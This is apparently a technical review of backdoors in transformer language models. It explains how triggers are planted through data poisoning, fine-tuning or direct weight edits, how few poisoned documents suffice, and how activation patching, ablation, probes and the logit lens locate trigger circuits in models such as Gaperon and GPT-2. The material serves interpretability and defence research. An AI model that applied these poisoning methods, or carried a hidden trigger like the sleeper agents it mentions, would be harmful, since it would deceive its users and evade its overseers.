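# How Backdoor Triggers Take Over Neurons and Weights in Transformer Language Models

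## What is a backdoor, and which parts of a language model could carry it?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger is a word, phrase or other property of the input that an attacker or researcher chose in advance. The planted behaviour, called the target behaviour, might be switching language, printing a fixed sentence, or answering a request the model would otherwise refuse. On input without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model behaves like an ordinary one.

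Researchers who study the internals of backdoored models want to know which parts respond to the trigger, how its effect travels through the network, and whether disabling those parts removes the backdoor. Most of their evidence comes from open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters whose triggers they already knew. A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and isn't working with an open model of this size.

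One of the most closely studied backdoors is harmless. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, released a family of English-French language models and planted a phrase of three Latin words in the training text. When this trigger phrase appears in an English passage, the model continues the passage in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the training samples with the phrase masked. In one of them, the trigger comes partway through an English sentence about software for analysing "large volumes", and the sentence then continues on the same subject in French with "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle".

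The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Godey and colleagues put the French trigger into 1,000 web documents that were not in the training data. The ASR was 91.2% in their 1.5-billion-parameter model (later papers call it "1B"), 98.9% at 8 billion and 99.3% at 24 billion.

A good backdoor has a high attack success rate (ASR) and stays inactive without its trigger. A model that switched to French after every input would have an ASR of 100%, but its owner would notice at once. So researchers also report clean accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, and sometimes near-trigger accuracy, which is how often it behaves normally after a phrase that only resembles the trigger.

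There are too many possible trigger phrases to find the right one by guessing. The trigger in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is "Quartz ledger:", which the model's tokenizer splits into four tokens (words or fragments of words). With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

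The usual method is data poisoning. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write it down as follows. Start with a clean dataset $D_c$ of inputs $x_c$ and correct outputs $y_c$. Take some of these pairs, insert the trigger into the input, and replace the output with the target behaviour. The altered pairs $(x_p, y_p)$ form the poisoned dataset $D_p$. Training then looks for the parameters

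$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{(x_c,y_c)\sim D_c}\, L_c(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x_p,y_p)\sim D_p}\, L_p(f_\theta(x_p), y_p) \Big]$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, and each loss $L$ measures how far that prediction is from the output in the data. The first term trains the model to behave normally on clean examples, the second trains it to produce the target behaviour on triggered ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

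An attacker who can only add documents to the training data can't choose $\lambda$ directly. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens is poisoned, the effective weight is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which may be tiny. That can still be enough to install the backdoor, presumably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. The first term then barely depends on what the model does after the trigger, so training on clean text does little to counteract the backdoor.

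The objective also constrains only the model's outputs, not which weights change to produce them. Two models with the same ASR could in principle implement the same backdoor in quite different places, so experiments are needed to locate it.

Attackers can plant a backdoor at several stages. The earliest is pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Gaperon's backdoors were planted during pretraining.

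Researchers can also add backdoors by resuming pretraining on a finished model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) taught existing models up to eight backdoors each this way. One backdoor makes a model output "MY NAME IS BOB" after the words "Toska Meraki Tartle". Training took 50 steps, with 1% of the examples in each batch poisoned for each backdoor. At their batch size of 1,024, that is roughly 500 poisoned examples per backdoor.

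Yu and colleagues call fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task or turns it into an assistant, the mainstream way to insert a backdoor. They fine-tuned their model for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change the whole network. Khilar cites an attack, TrojFM, that tunes only the trigger tokens' entries in the table of input vectors and reaches an attack success rate above 93%. An attacker who has the model file can also skip poisoned training and edit the weights directly, as BadEdit does with feed-forward layers.

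How a backdoor was inserted affects how researchers can study it later. A fine-tuned model usually has a clean predecessor, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows exactly what fine-tuning changed. Gaperon has no clean version to compare against, because every model in the family was trained on the planted data. Its backdoor formed alongside everything else the model learned, so researchers have to separate the two by comparing how the model processes input with and without the trigger.

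### How little poisoned data it takes

Earlier work on poisoning in pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, some models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At the two smaller sizes, others trained on half or double that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random.

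Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, so the target behaviour was producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required 0.1% of the larger model's training text, an attacker would have needed about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

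The pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, largely regardless of the poisoning rate, which they varied between 0.1% and 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

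This is strong evidence that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but weaker evidence about finished products. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, limits the pretraining result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the Pythia experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

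### Why researchers plant harmless triggers

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for studying a trigger that makes a model switch to French instead of one that makes it behave harmfully. First, training a model to misbehave after a trigger can also worsen its behaviour elsewhere, which would affect anyone who builds on that model. Second, harmfulness is hard to score, while the model's preference for French words over English ones is a single number that changes smoothly as researchers interfere with the network. A language switch also appears in a raw pretrained model, so researchers don't need to turn it into an assistant first.

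Gaperon was built partly for such studies. Godey and colleagues inserted 25,600 poisoned samples for the French trigger and another 25,600 for a German one, spread through a training run of 2 to 4 trillion tokens so that the model trained on each sample once. Each trigger had about a hundred times as many samples as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, so Gaperon can't be used to find how little poison is enough. It is useful because it has a trigger that nearly always fires, in models trained on far more text than the 260 billion tokens of Souly's largest run. Lasnier and colleagues chose it for its high ASR. The German trigger fires almost as often as the French one (89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0% at the three model sizes), but Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tried to trace it, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data, and they report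 results only for the French trigger.

A second public testbed uses much less poisoned data. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe open multilingual models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds an odd string of letters, digits and symbols, and gets an answer in German. They included each conversation twice in the training data to see whether a behaviour taught by so few examples, and not reinforced later, would persist through the rest of training.

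That makes 100 exposures in all, which was too few to implant the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The two behaviours differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the Apertus trigger works reliably. Gaperon is the safer choice for tracing a mechanism, because that requires a backdoor that fires on nearly every test input.

The drawback of studying harmless triggers is that a mechanism that switches languages may not resemble the one behind a dangerous backdoor, such as those in the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. Those backdoors persisted through safety training.

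### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. In Gaperon-8B the vector has 4,096 entries, and the three-word French trigger takes up nine tokens and so nine vectors. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Yu and colleagues write the update as

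$$h_i^t = h_{i-1}^t + a_i^t + m_i^t$$

where $h_i^t$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $i$, $a_i^t$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m_i^t$ is the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP layer. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part, which the formula leaves out.) Since everything works by addition, a vector that one layer writes stays in the stream until some later part adds its opposite.

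Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of separate attention heads, 32 per layer in Gaperon-8B and so 1,024 in the whole model. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mixture of information from them. The layer's attention output is the sum over its $n$ heads:

$$a_i^t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}^t$$

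A researcher can therefore remove or replace one head's term and leave the others as they were.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. Write $u$ for its input, $h_{i-1}^t + a_i^t$. Then

$$m_i^t = W_{down}\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,u) \odot W_{up}\,u\big)$$

where the $W$s are matrices of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The large bracket produces a list of numbers, one for each hidden unit, and these hidden units are the neurons. If $z_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the matching column of $W_{down}$, the output is simply $\sum_k z_k w_k$. A neuron's input weights thus determine what makes it active, and its column determines what it then adds to the stream. The simplest backdoor one could imagine is a single neuron whose input weights match the trigger and whose column pushes towards French.

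After the last layer, one more matrix maps the residual stream to a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. It computes these probabilities from the residual stream at the last position of the input. Only this position has access to the whole input, since each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

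### Three jobs for any backdoor

Kulumba and colleagues point out that for every triggered behaviour, the model has to recognise the trigger, carry a signal to the last position, and change the output there. The architecture limits which parts of the model can perform each step.

A model needs attention to recognise a trigger of several tokens. Gaperon's French trigger starts as nine vectors at nine positions, and no MLP layer can combine them until attention heads have moved their information to one position. A one-token trigger is easier to recognise because a neuron in the first layer could respond directly to that token's vector.

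The signal has to move both between positions and between layers. Attention heads again move it between positions, and they have to reach further back when the trigger is further from the end of the prompt. The residual stream can carry it through many layers without help from any other component, because whatever enters the stream early stays there unless something cancels it.

The output changes only if the residual stream at the last position points towards French words and away from English ones when it reaches the final projection. MLP neurons or late-layer attention heads could push it in that direction. The signal may also point that way from the moment the model recognizes the trigger, in which case no separate conversion step is needed.

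The three jobs need not be done by three separate sets of parts. One MLP layer might both recognise a trigger and change the output, while a hundred attention heads might each carry a little of the signal. Blocking any one of the jobs would stop the backdoor, but the parts that do it may also process ordinary text. If the neurons that turn the signal into French are the ones the model uses whenever it writes French, removing them would also damage its ability to write French for legitimate requests.

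## How do researchers find the parts that a trigger uses?

The main method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. For a language-switching backdoor this takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes an English prompt followed by the trigger, and the researcher saves its activations. The model prefers French words as the next token.
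2. In the corrupted run, the researcher destroys the trigger, for instance by replacing the vectors of its tokens with random numbers. The model goes back to preferring English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that one activation gets its saved value from the clean run. If the output moves back towards French, that activation carries some of the trigger's effect.

"Clean" here means that the behaviour under study is intact, so the clean run is the one with the trigger. (In data poisoning it is the other way round: clean data has no trigger.)

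The researcher repeats the third run for every part worth testing. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to single heads or neurons. The most fine-grained version, path patching, lets the restored activation reach only one chosen later part. It can show whether a head changes the output directly or through a later MLP layer.

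Restoring the residual stream at layer 20 also restores everything that layers 1 to 19 wrote at that position, so a strong effect doesn't mean that layer 20 contributed to it. The point where the effect begins to grow from one layer to the next is more informative.

### Scoring a patch

Kulumba and colleagues score the output by its logit difference. They take a set $F$ of typical French tokens and a set $E$ of typical English ones, and compare their average logits at the last position:

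$$LD = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} \text{logit}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \text{logit}(t)$$

A positive value means that the model leans towards French. The effect of a patch is then the share of the lost logit difference that it brings back:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}} \times 100\%$$

In Gaperon-8B, the median logit difference was about 5.5 in the clean run and −0.9 when noise replaced the trigger. Suppose, hypothetically, that patching one part raised the noised run's difference to 3.1. That would recover 4.0 of the 6.4 points lost, or 62.5%.

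Kulumba and colleagues also tried replacing the trigger with common English words, which gave a corrupted median of −2.4. With that baseline, the same patched score of 3.1 recovers 5.5 of the 7.9 points lost, or about 70%. If the patch instead added the same 4.0 points to the lower baseline, it would recover only about 51%. Readers can therefore learn little from a recovery percentage unless they know how the researcher corrupted the input.

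The logit difference between French and English words is a steadier measure than the probability of a French word. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by parts of the model that make French and English words equally more likely.

However, this measure can mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model can wipe out its preference for English. On the figures above, moving from −2.4 to 0 would count as 30% recovery even if the patch carried no information about the trigger. Checking the French logits separately guards against this mistake. Lasnier and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the log-probability of the first token of the actual continuation, but that measure barely changes once the token is already very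 likely.

### Restoring a part and removing it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore some of the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is a form of ablation, tests whether the part is necessary. Kulumba and colleagues report the result of this second test as mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery, so 100% mitigation means that the output has fallen fully to the corrupted level.

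Restoring a head and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head matters. Suppose two heads each copy a different piece of the trigger, and the backdoor fires only if both pieces arrive. Restoring one head does nothing, because the other piece is still missing, but removing either head stops the backdoor. If either head is enough alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one does nothing.

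Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how far apart the tests are. Write $Y_{11}$ for the output when both the part and the rest of the network are in their clean state, $Y_{10}$ when only the part is clean, $Y_{01}$ when only the rest is clean, and $Y_{00}$ when neither is. Restoring the part has the effect $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, and removing it has the effect $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$. The gap between them is an interaction term:

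$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

If a backdoor that fires counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, INT is +1 when both heads are needed for the backdoor to fire and −1 when either head alone is enough.

The interaction is also provably small when the clean and corrupted inputs produce similar activations. In GPT-2 small, the two tests ranked the heads in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Another task uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When the corrupted version replaced all the names, the correlation fell as low as 0.15, in GPT-2 medium. A trigger study should therefore run both tests and use a corrupted prompt that, apart from the trigger, differs as little as possible from the clean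 one.

Real models contain parts that can stand in for each other. In the John-and-Mary task, ablating an important head makes "backup" heads take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore understate how important they are together.

### What to put in a part's place

An ablation replaces an activation with another value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampled ablation uses its value from a run on another input.

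Replacing a part's output with zero is simple but arbitrary, because later layers may never have received a zero from that part in training. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. An average can also be a value that later layers never received in training. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of activations on a circle, whose average is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling uses a value that the model does produce.

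Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters so much. Replacing an activation deletes information, and researchers want to measure the effect of that deletion. But the replacement can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, this constant did, for the median component, only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as random resampling. Most of the apparent importance under these older methods therefore came from spoofing. Using a value from a closely matched prompt worked far better, since the best constant did 88.9% as much damage.

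For a backdoor, the choice of inputs to average over also matters, because a mean over triggered inputs would leave much of the trigger's signal in place. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, therefore averaged over inputs without the trigger. The models they studied included small GPT-2-style models trained to switch from positive to negative words after a trigger word. They also tried copying activations from untriggered runs into triggered ones, but nearly every swap removed the negative words. They concluded that the inserted activations probably disrupted the model too much for the test to locate the parts the trigger used.

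### Noise or neutral words

The usual way to corrupt a trigger is to replace its token vectors with Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with swapping in a similar phrase, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". It found different heads in GPT-2 small depending on the method. On a fact-recall task in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping.

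Researchers suspect that adding noise disrupts the mechanism they wanted to study. On normal John-and-Mary prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After noise was added, they put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other. Swapping a name instead preserved the original pattern, except that the two names traded places.

Zhang and Nanda give three more warnings:

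- Probability can hide parts that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already cut the answer's probability to 3%, a harmful head can lower it by at most 3 points, and one of the two known harmful heads escaped detection for this reason.
- Patching several neighbouring layers together exaggerates how concentrated an effect is. In GPT-2 XL it gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.
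- Corrupting a different word of the same prompt can reveal different heads. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the first two names found nearly all of them.

Kulumba and colleagues checked the first problem, noise, on an actual backdoor. When they replaced the trigger with Gaussian noise, Gaperon-8B produced repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text in 6 of 10 test cases. They then reran their main measurements on 30 prompts, using random common English words such as "the" and "of" instead of noise. As shown above, the median gap between the clean and corrupted scores was smaller with noise (6.4 points) than with words (7.9), although they had worried that noise would widen it.

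At the layers tested from layer 7 onwards, the recoveries under the two corruptions agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the residual stream at the last position recovered 1% under noise and 47% under neutral words. The researchers attribute this gap to heads in the next few layers, which still have to read from the trigger's positions and can't work properly when those positions hold noise. So the late-layer results look reliable, but the percentage recovered at an early layer depends heavily on which corruption is used.

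Patching with real activations can also create states that the model never reaches normally, for example when a researcher replaces only some entries of a vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common across several methods. It may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, or it may activate a pathway that produces the expected answer but plays no role on normal inputs.

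Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how easy it is to spot patching successes that rely on them. One obvious check, measuring how far the patched activation lies from normal ones, did worse than chance on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Their alternative limits later neurons to their normal ranges and measures how much of the answer disappears.

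In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, that test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% in one setting, where researchers had trained the intervention to succeed without using the directions that normally carry the information. The test often misses pathways in which each neuron individually stays within its normal range. Ordinary patching is probably safer than a trained intervention, but the risk matters in backdoored models because they are designed to contain a pathway that is inactive on ordinary input.

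### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. Kulumba and colleagues trained one per layer to tell French from English, using residual-stream vectors from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. If a probe works, the activations contain the information in a readable form, but later layers may not use it.

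A probe can also miss a signal that is present. A probe trained on natural French finds only signals that resemble natural French. In Gaperon-8B's middle layers, such a probe classified triggered text as English, although ablation showed that the trigger's signal was there.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final projection $W_U$ to a residual-stream vector $h$ from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

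$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}(h)\,W_U$$

The logit lens takes an activation from inside the model and applies LayerNorm, the rescaling that the model normally uses before its output projection, and then the projection itself. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applied to the output of a single head or MLP layer, the lens shows which tokens that part pushes the model towards. For a language-switching backdoor, a researcher could look for the first layer whose output favours French tokens.

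The logit lens assumes that early layers use the same directions for words as the last layer, which is often false. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that in BLOOM, the top word in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. A variant called the tuned lens trains a translation for each layer to correct this. Even then, a head that passes on the trigger without favouring any particular word may look unimportant, because its effect appears only after a later part acts on its output. Like probes, the lens finds correlations, so researchers follow it up with patching or ablation.

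### Controls for a trigger study

Replacing the trigger with noise or common words also removes a strange Latin phrase from an English text, so parts of the model that react to any Latin phrase will seem to belong to the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues therefore built ten fake Latin triggers for each language. Each has the same number of tokens as the real trigger, divided among its words in the same way. In the corrupted run, a randomly chosen fake replaces the real trigger. Matching the tokens prevents differences in length from affecting the result, and choosing at random keeps any single fake phrase from dominating it.

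Scrambling the trigger is a stricter test of whether order matters. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens of the French trigger, and the model then favored French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. They had to shuffle tokens rather than whole words because the backdoor still fires about 96% of the time with four of the five other word orders.

The recovery formula is unreliable for this control because corrupting a scrambled trigger hardly changes the output. The denominator is therefore close to zero, and tiny fluctuations become huge percentages. For these prompts, Kulumba and colleagues report the logit difference itself.

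Ablation needs a different control, because removing any ten heads may harm a model. Lasnier and colleagues ablated the top-ranked heads, measured the perplexity of the target-language continuation, and compared it with the perplexity after ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. Only the amount by which the first perplexity exceeds the second is evidence that the top-ranked heads matter for the behaviour.

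Some parts respond to French in general and not to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with random pretraining text with the trigger removed. A part that is active on both triggered prompts and translation requests may be responding only to the output language or the task of translating.

They add a check for ablations that first replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction, as happens with sparse autoencoders. The reconstruction alone might break the backdoor, so they count the ablation only if the model still switches language at least half the time before they remove anything from the reconstruction.

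### Why not compare a clean model with a poisoned one?

Researchers can also compare the poisoned model with the clean model it was fine-tuned from, if they have it. This seems more direct, but many of the differences may have nothing to do with the trigger. Poisoned fine-tuning usually includes many ordinary examples, which change the model's style and skills, and the model can learn to produce the target behaviour even when the trigger is absent.

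Lasnier and colleagues raise this objection to a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer, who compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed in the later layers. Those differences could come from the backdoor or from other effects of the poisoning. A model trained on the same examples without the poison would be a better comparison, but it still wouldn't separate the trigger's mechanism from the poison's side effects. If a researcher instead runs one poisoned model with a real trigger and then a fake one, the weights stay the same and only the input differs.

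### All of this needs triggered inputs

Even a well-controlled result applies only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces the difference between the clean and corrupted inputs, so it can miss a part that is active in both. If researchers find a mechanism with the trigger at the end of short English passages, other parts may also be involved when the trigger comes at the start of a long conversation.

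The larger limit is that these methods require the trigger, or at least a set of inputs that contain it. Patching requires a run in which the backdoor fires. A probe for the trigger requires labelled examples, and the logit lens can show a layer promoting the target behaviour only on an input that produces it. Without triggered inputs, a researcher can still ablate heads in a suspect model but can't measure whether doing so removed the backdoor.

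Lamparth and Reuel replace whole parts of the model with simplified versions built from the main directions of those parts' activations. The researcher doesn't need to know the trigger for this, but it has to occur somewhere in the dataset. A defender who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't have such a dataset either.

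## How can an MLP layer link a trigger to a behaviour?

An MLP layer can work like a lookup table in which each neuron is one entry, and such a table could easily store a backdoor. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call a neuron's input weights its key and the vector it adds to the residual stream its value. The better the input matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds.

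They tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, they had more to do with meaning, such as passages about television shows. A rare trigger word is a superficial pattern, so one would expect an early layer to detect it.

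The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into scores over the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and compared its top word with the next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 upwards agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. So an early neuron that detects a trigger probably writes something that later layers use, rather than the target words themselves.

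A backdoor is also unlikely to occupy a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word didn't match any single neuron's top word. Individual neurons are still worth inspecting, because *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds them almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with a separately trained tool.

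### A backdoor in a three-layer model

Lamparth and Reuel describe their study as the first to connect a language model's backdoor with its MLP layers. They began with toy models of 338,000 parameters, which have three layers, four attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

The training data consisted of word sequences without grammar, built from 250 positive and 250 negative words, and the model learned to follow each word with another of the same kind. (A second version added 250 neutral words.) The researchers then fine-tuned the model on data in which 3% of the samples were poisoned. In those samples, positive words came before the trigger, which was itself a positive word such as "love", and negative words came after it.

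The score is the share of negative words among the model's ten highest-ranked next words. After an ordinary positive word and then the trigger, it was 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model, compared with 0.01 after two ordinary positive words. The backdoor clearly worked, but after the trigger most of the top ten words were still positive.

Fine-tuning gave the trigger its own representation. After the first layer, the residual-stream vectors for positive, negative and neutral words formed three clusters, and those for the trigger formed a fourth, although the trigger is a positive word. In the lookup-table picture, a key in a later layer can match this distinct representation.

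To find the parts that turn this state into negative words, they mean-ablated one part at a time. Ablating any one of the three MLP layers reduced the score to 0.00 in both models. Ablating the second layer's attention raised the score to 0.44 and 0.63. Ablating the third layer's attention gave mixed results, with 0.08 in one model and 0.50 in the other. Ablating the first layer's attention also reduced the score to 0.00, but the model's output no longer made sense.

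In the three-sentiment model, the logit lens showed that the first MLP's output at the trigger's position favoured only negative words, and the third MLP's output favoured them by three to one. The second MLP's output favoured only positive words, even though replacing that output with an average had stopped the backdoor. The second layer may pass on a signal that the third converts, or the replacement may have disrupted the model. These two tests can't show which explanation is correct.

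Patching was inconclusive because it left a score between 0.00 and 0.03 for all six attention and MLP parts. This may partly be because the replacement was an average over pairs of positive words, which could have pushed the output towards positive words regardless of what the original part was doing. The ablations used an average over both positive and negative inputs.

The design of the toy task also favours MLP layers. The trigger is a single word at the end of each test input, so the backdoor depends little on attention, and it is unsurprising that the MLP layers mattered most.

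### Rebuilding the backdoor from one direction

If an MLP layer produces the behaviour, a much simpler part that imitates its main effect should produce it too. Lamparth and Reuel call their version of this test principal component projection (PCP) ablation. They record a layer's outputs on many inputs, subtract the average, and find the directions along which the outputs vary most. They keep the first $r$ of these directions, $a_1$ to $a_r$, and replace the whole layer with

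$$f_{PCP}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

For each direction $a_i$, the replacement measures how far the hidden state $h$ points along it, multiplies the result by a scaling factor $\sigma_i$, and writes the product back along the same direction. Only the scaling factors remain to be set. A positive factor strengthens the stream's existing component along $a_i$, and a negative one weakens or reverses it.

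This mechanism is more limited than a lookup table because $a_i$ acts as both key and value, so it can only write the direction it detects. It can produce negative words after the trigger only if the trigger's vector already has a component along a direction that matters for sentiment. That fits the paper's assumption that fine-tuning also changes the trigger's input vector.

In the two-sentiment model, a single direction was enough. After the researchers replaced the first MLP, the third, or both, the trigger still gave a score of 0.35, and other word pairs behaved almost as before. The exact match at 0.35 isn't strong evidence, because they tuned $\sigma$ to reproduce the original scores. The stronger evidence is that one adjustable number could fit all five kinds of input at once.

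Changing $\sigma$ after fitting it changed the strength of the backdoor. With the first MLP replaced, lowering $\sigma$ to 60% of its fitted value reduced the trigger's score from 0.35 to 0.00, and raising it by 10% increased the score to 0.42. The scores for untriggered inputs didn't change. In the three-sentiment model, which needed two directions, reversing the sign of one factor raised the trigger's score from 0.23 to 0.41 and lowered the score after two negative words from 0.98 to 0.08, so the model produced negative words almost only after the trigger.

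As a control, they put a four-direction replacement in the second attention layer of the three-sentiment model. Halving all its factors moved the trigger's score only from 0.23 to 0.30, so inserting a replacement doesn't by itself make a layer control the backdoor's strength.

Replacing the first layer's MLP made the model much worse at ordinary text prediction. Its validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on, rose from 5.46 to 6.25. An untrained model started at 7.97. Replacing the third MLP left the loss at 5.46, presumably because by that point this small model has little left to do except shift its output towards one sentiment or the other.

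### The same tests on GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, on passages from books, again poisoning 3% of the samples. Each poisoned sample had a three-word trigger phrase, such as "albert and james", in its first two sentences and a highly toxic sentence later on. This task is closer to a real backdoor because the model has to detect several tokens and retain that information until it generates the toxic text.

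The attack success rate reported here is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. An average of 0.29 could mean that about three outputs in ten were plainly toxic, or that many were borderline.

Ablating one part at a time gave these values:

| Layer | Attention replaced by its average | MLP layer replaced by its average |
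|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Removing either part of layer 1 made the text incoherent, so those two values reveal little about the backdoor. Layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Among the rest, MLP layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 had the largest effects. Removing an attention layer after the first never brought the rate below 0.23.

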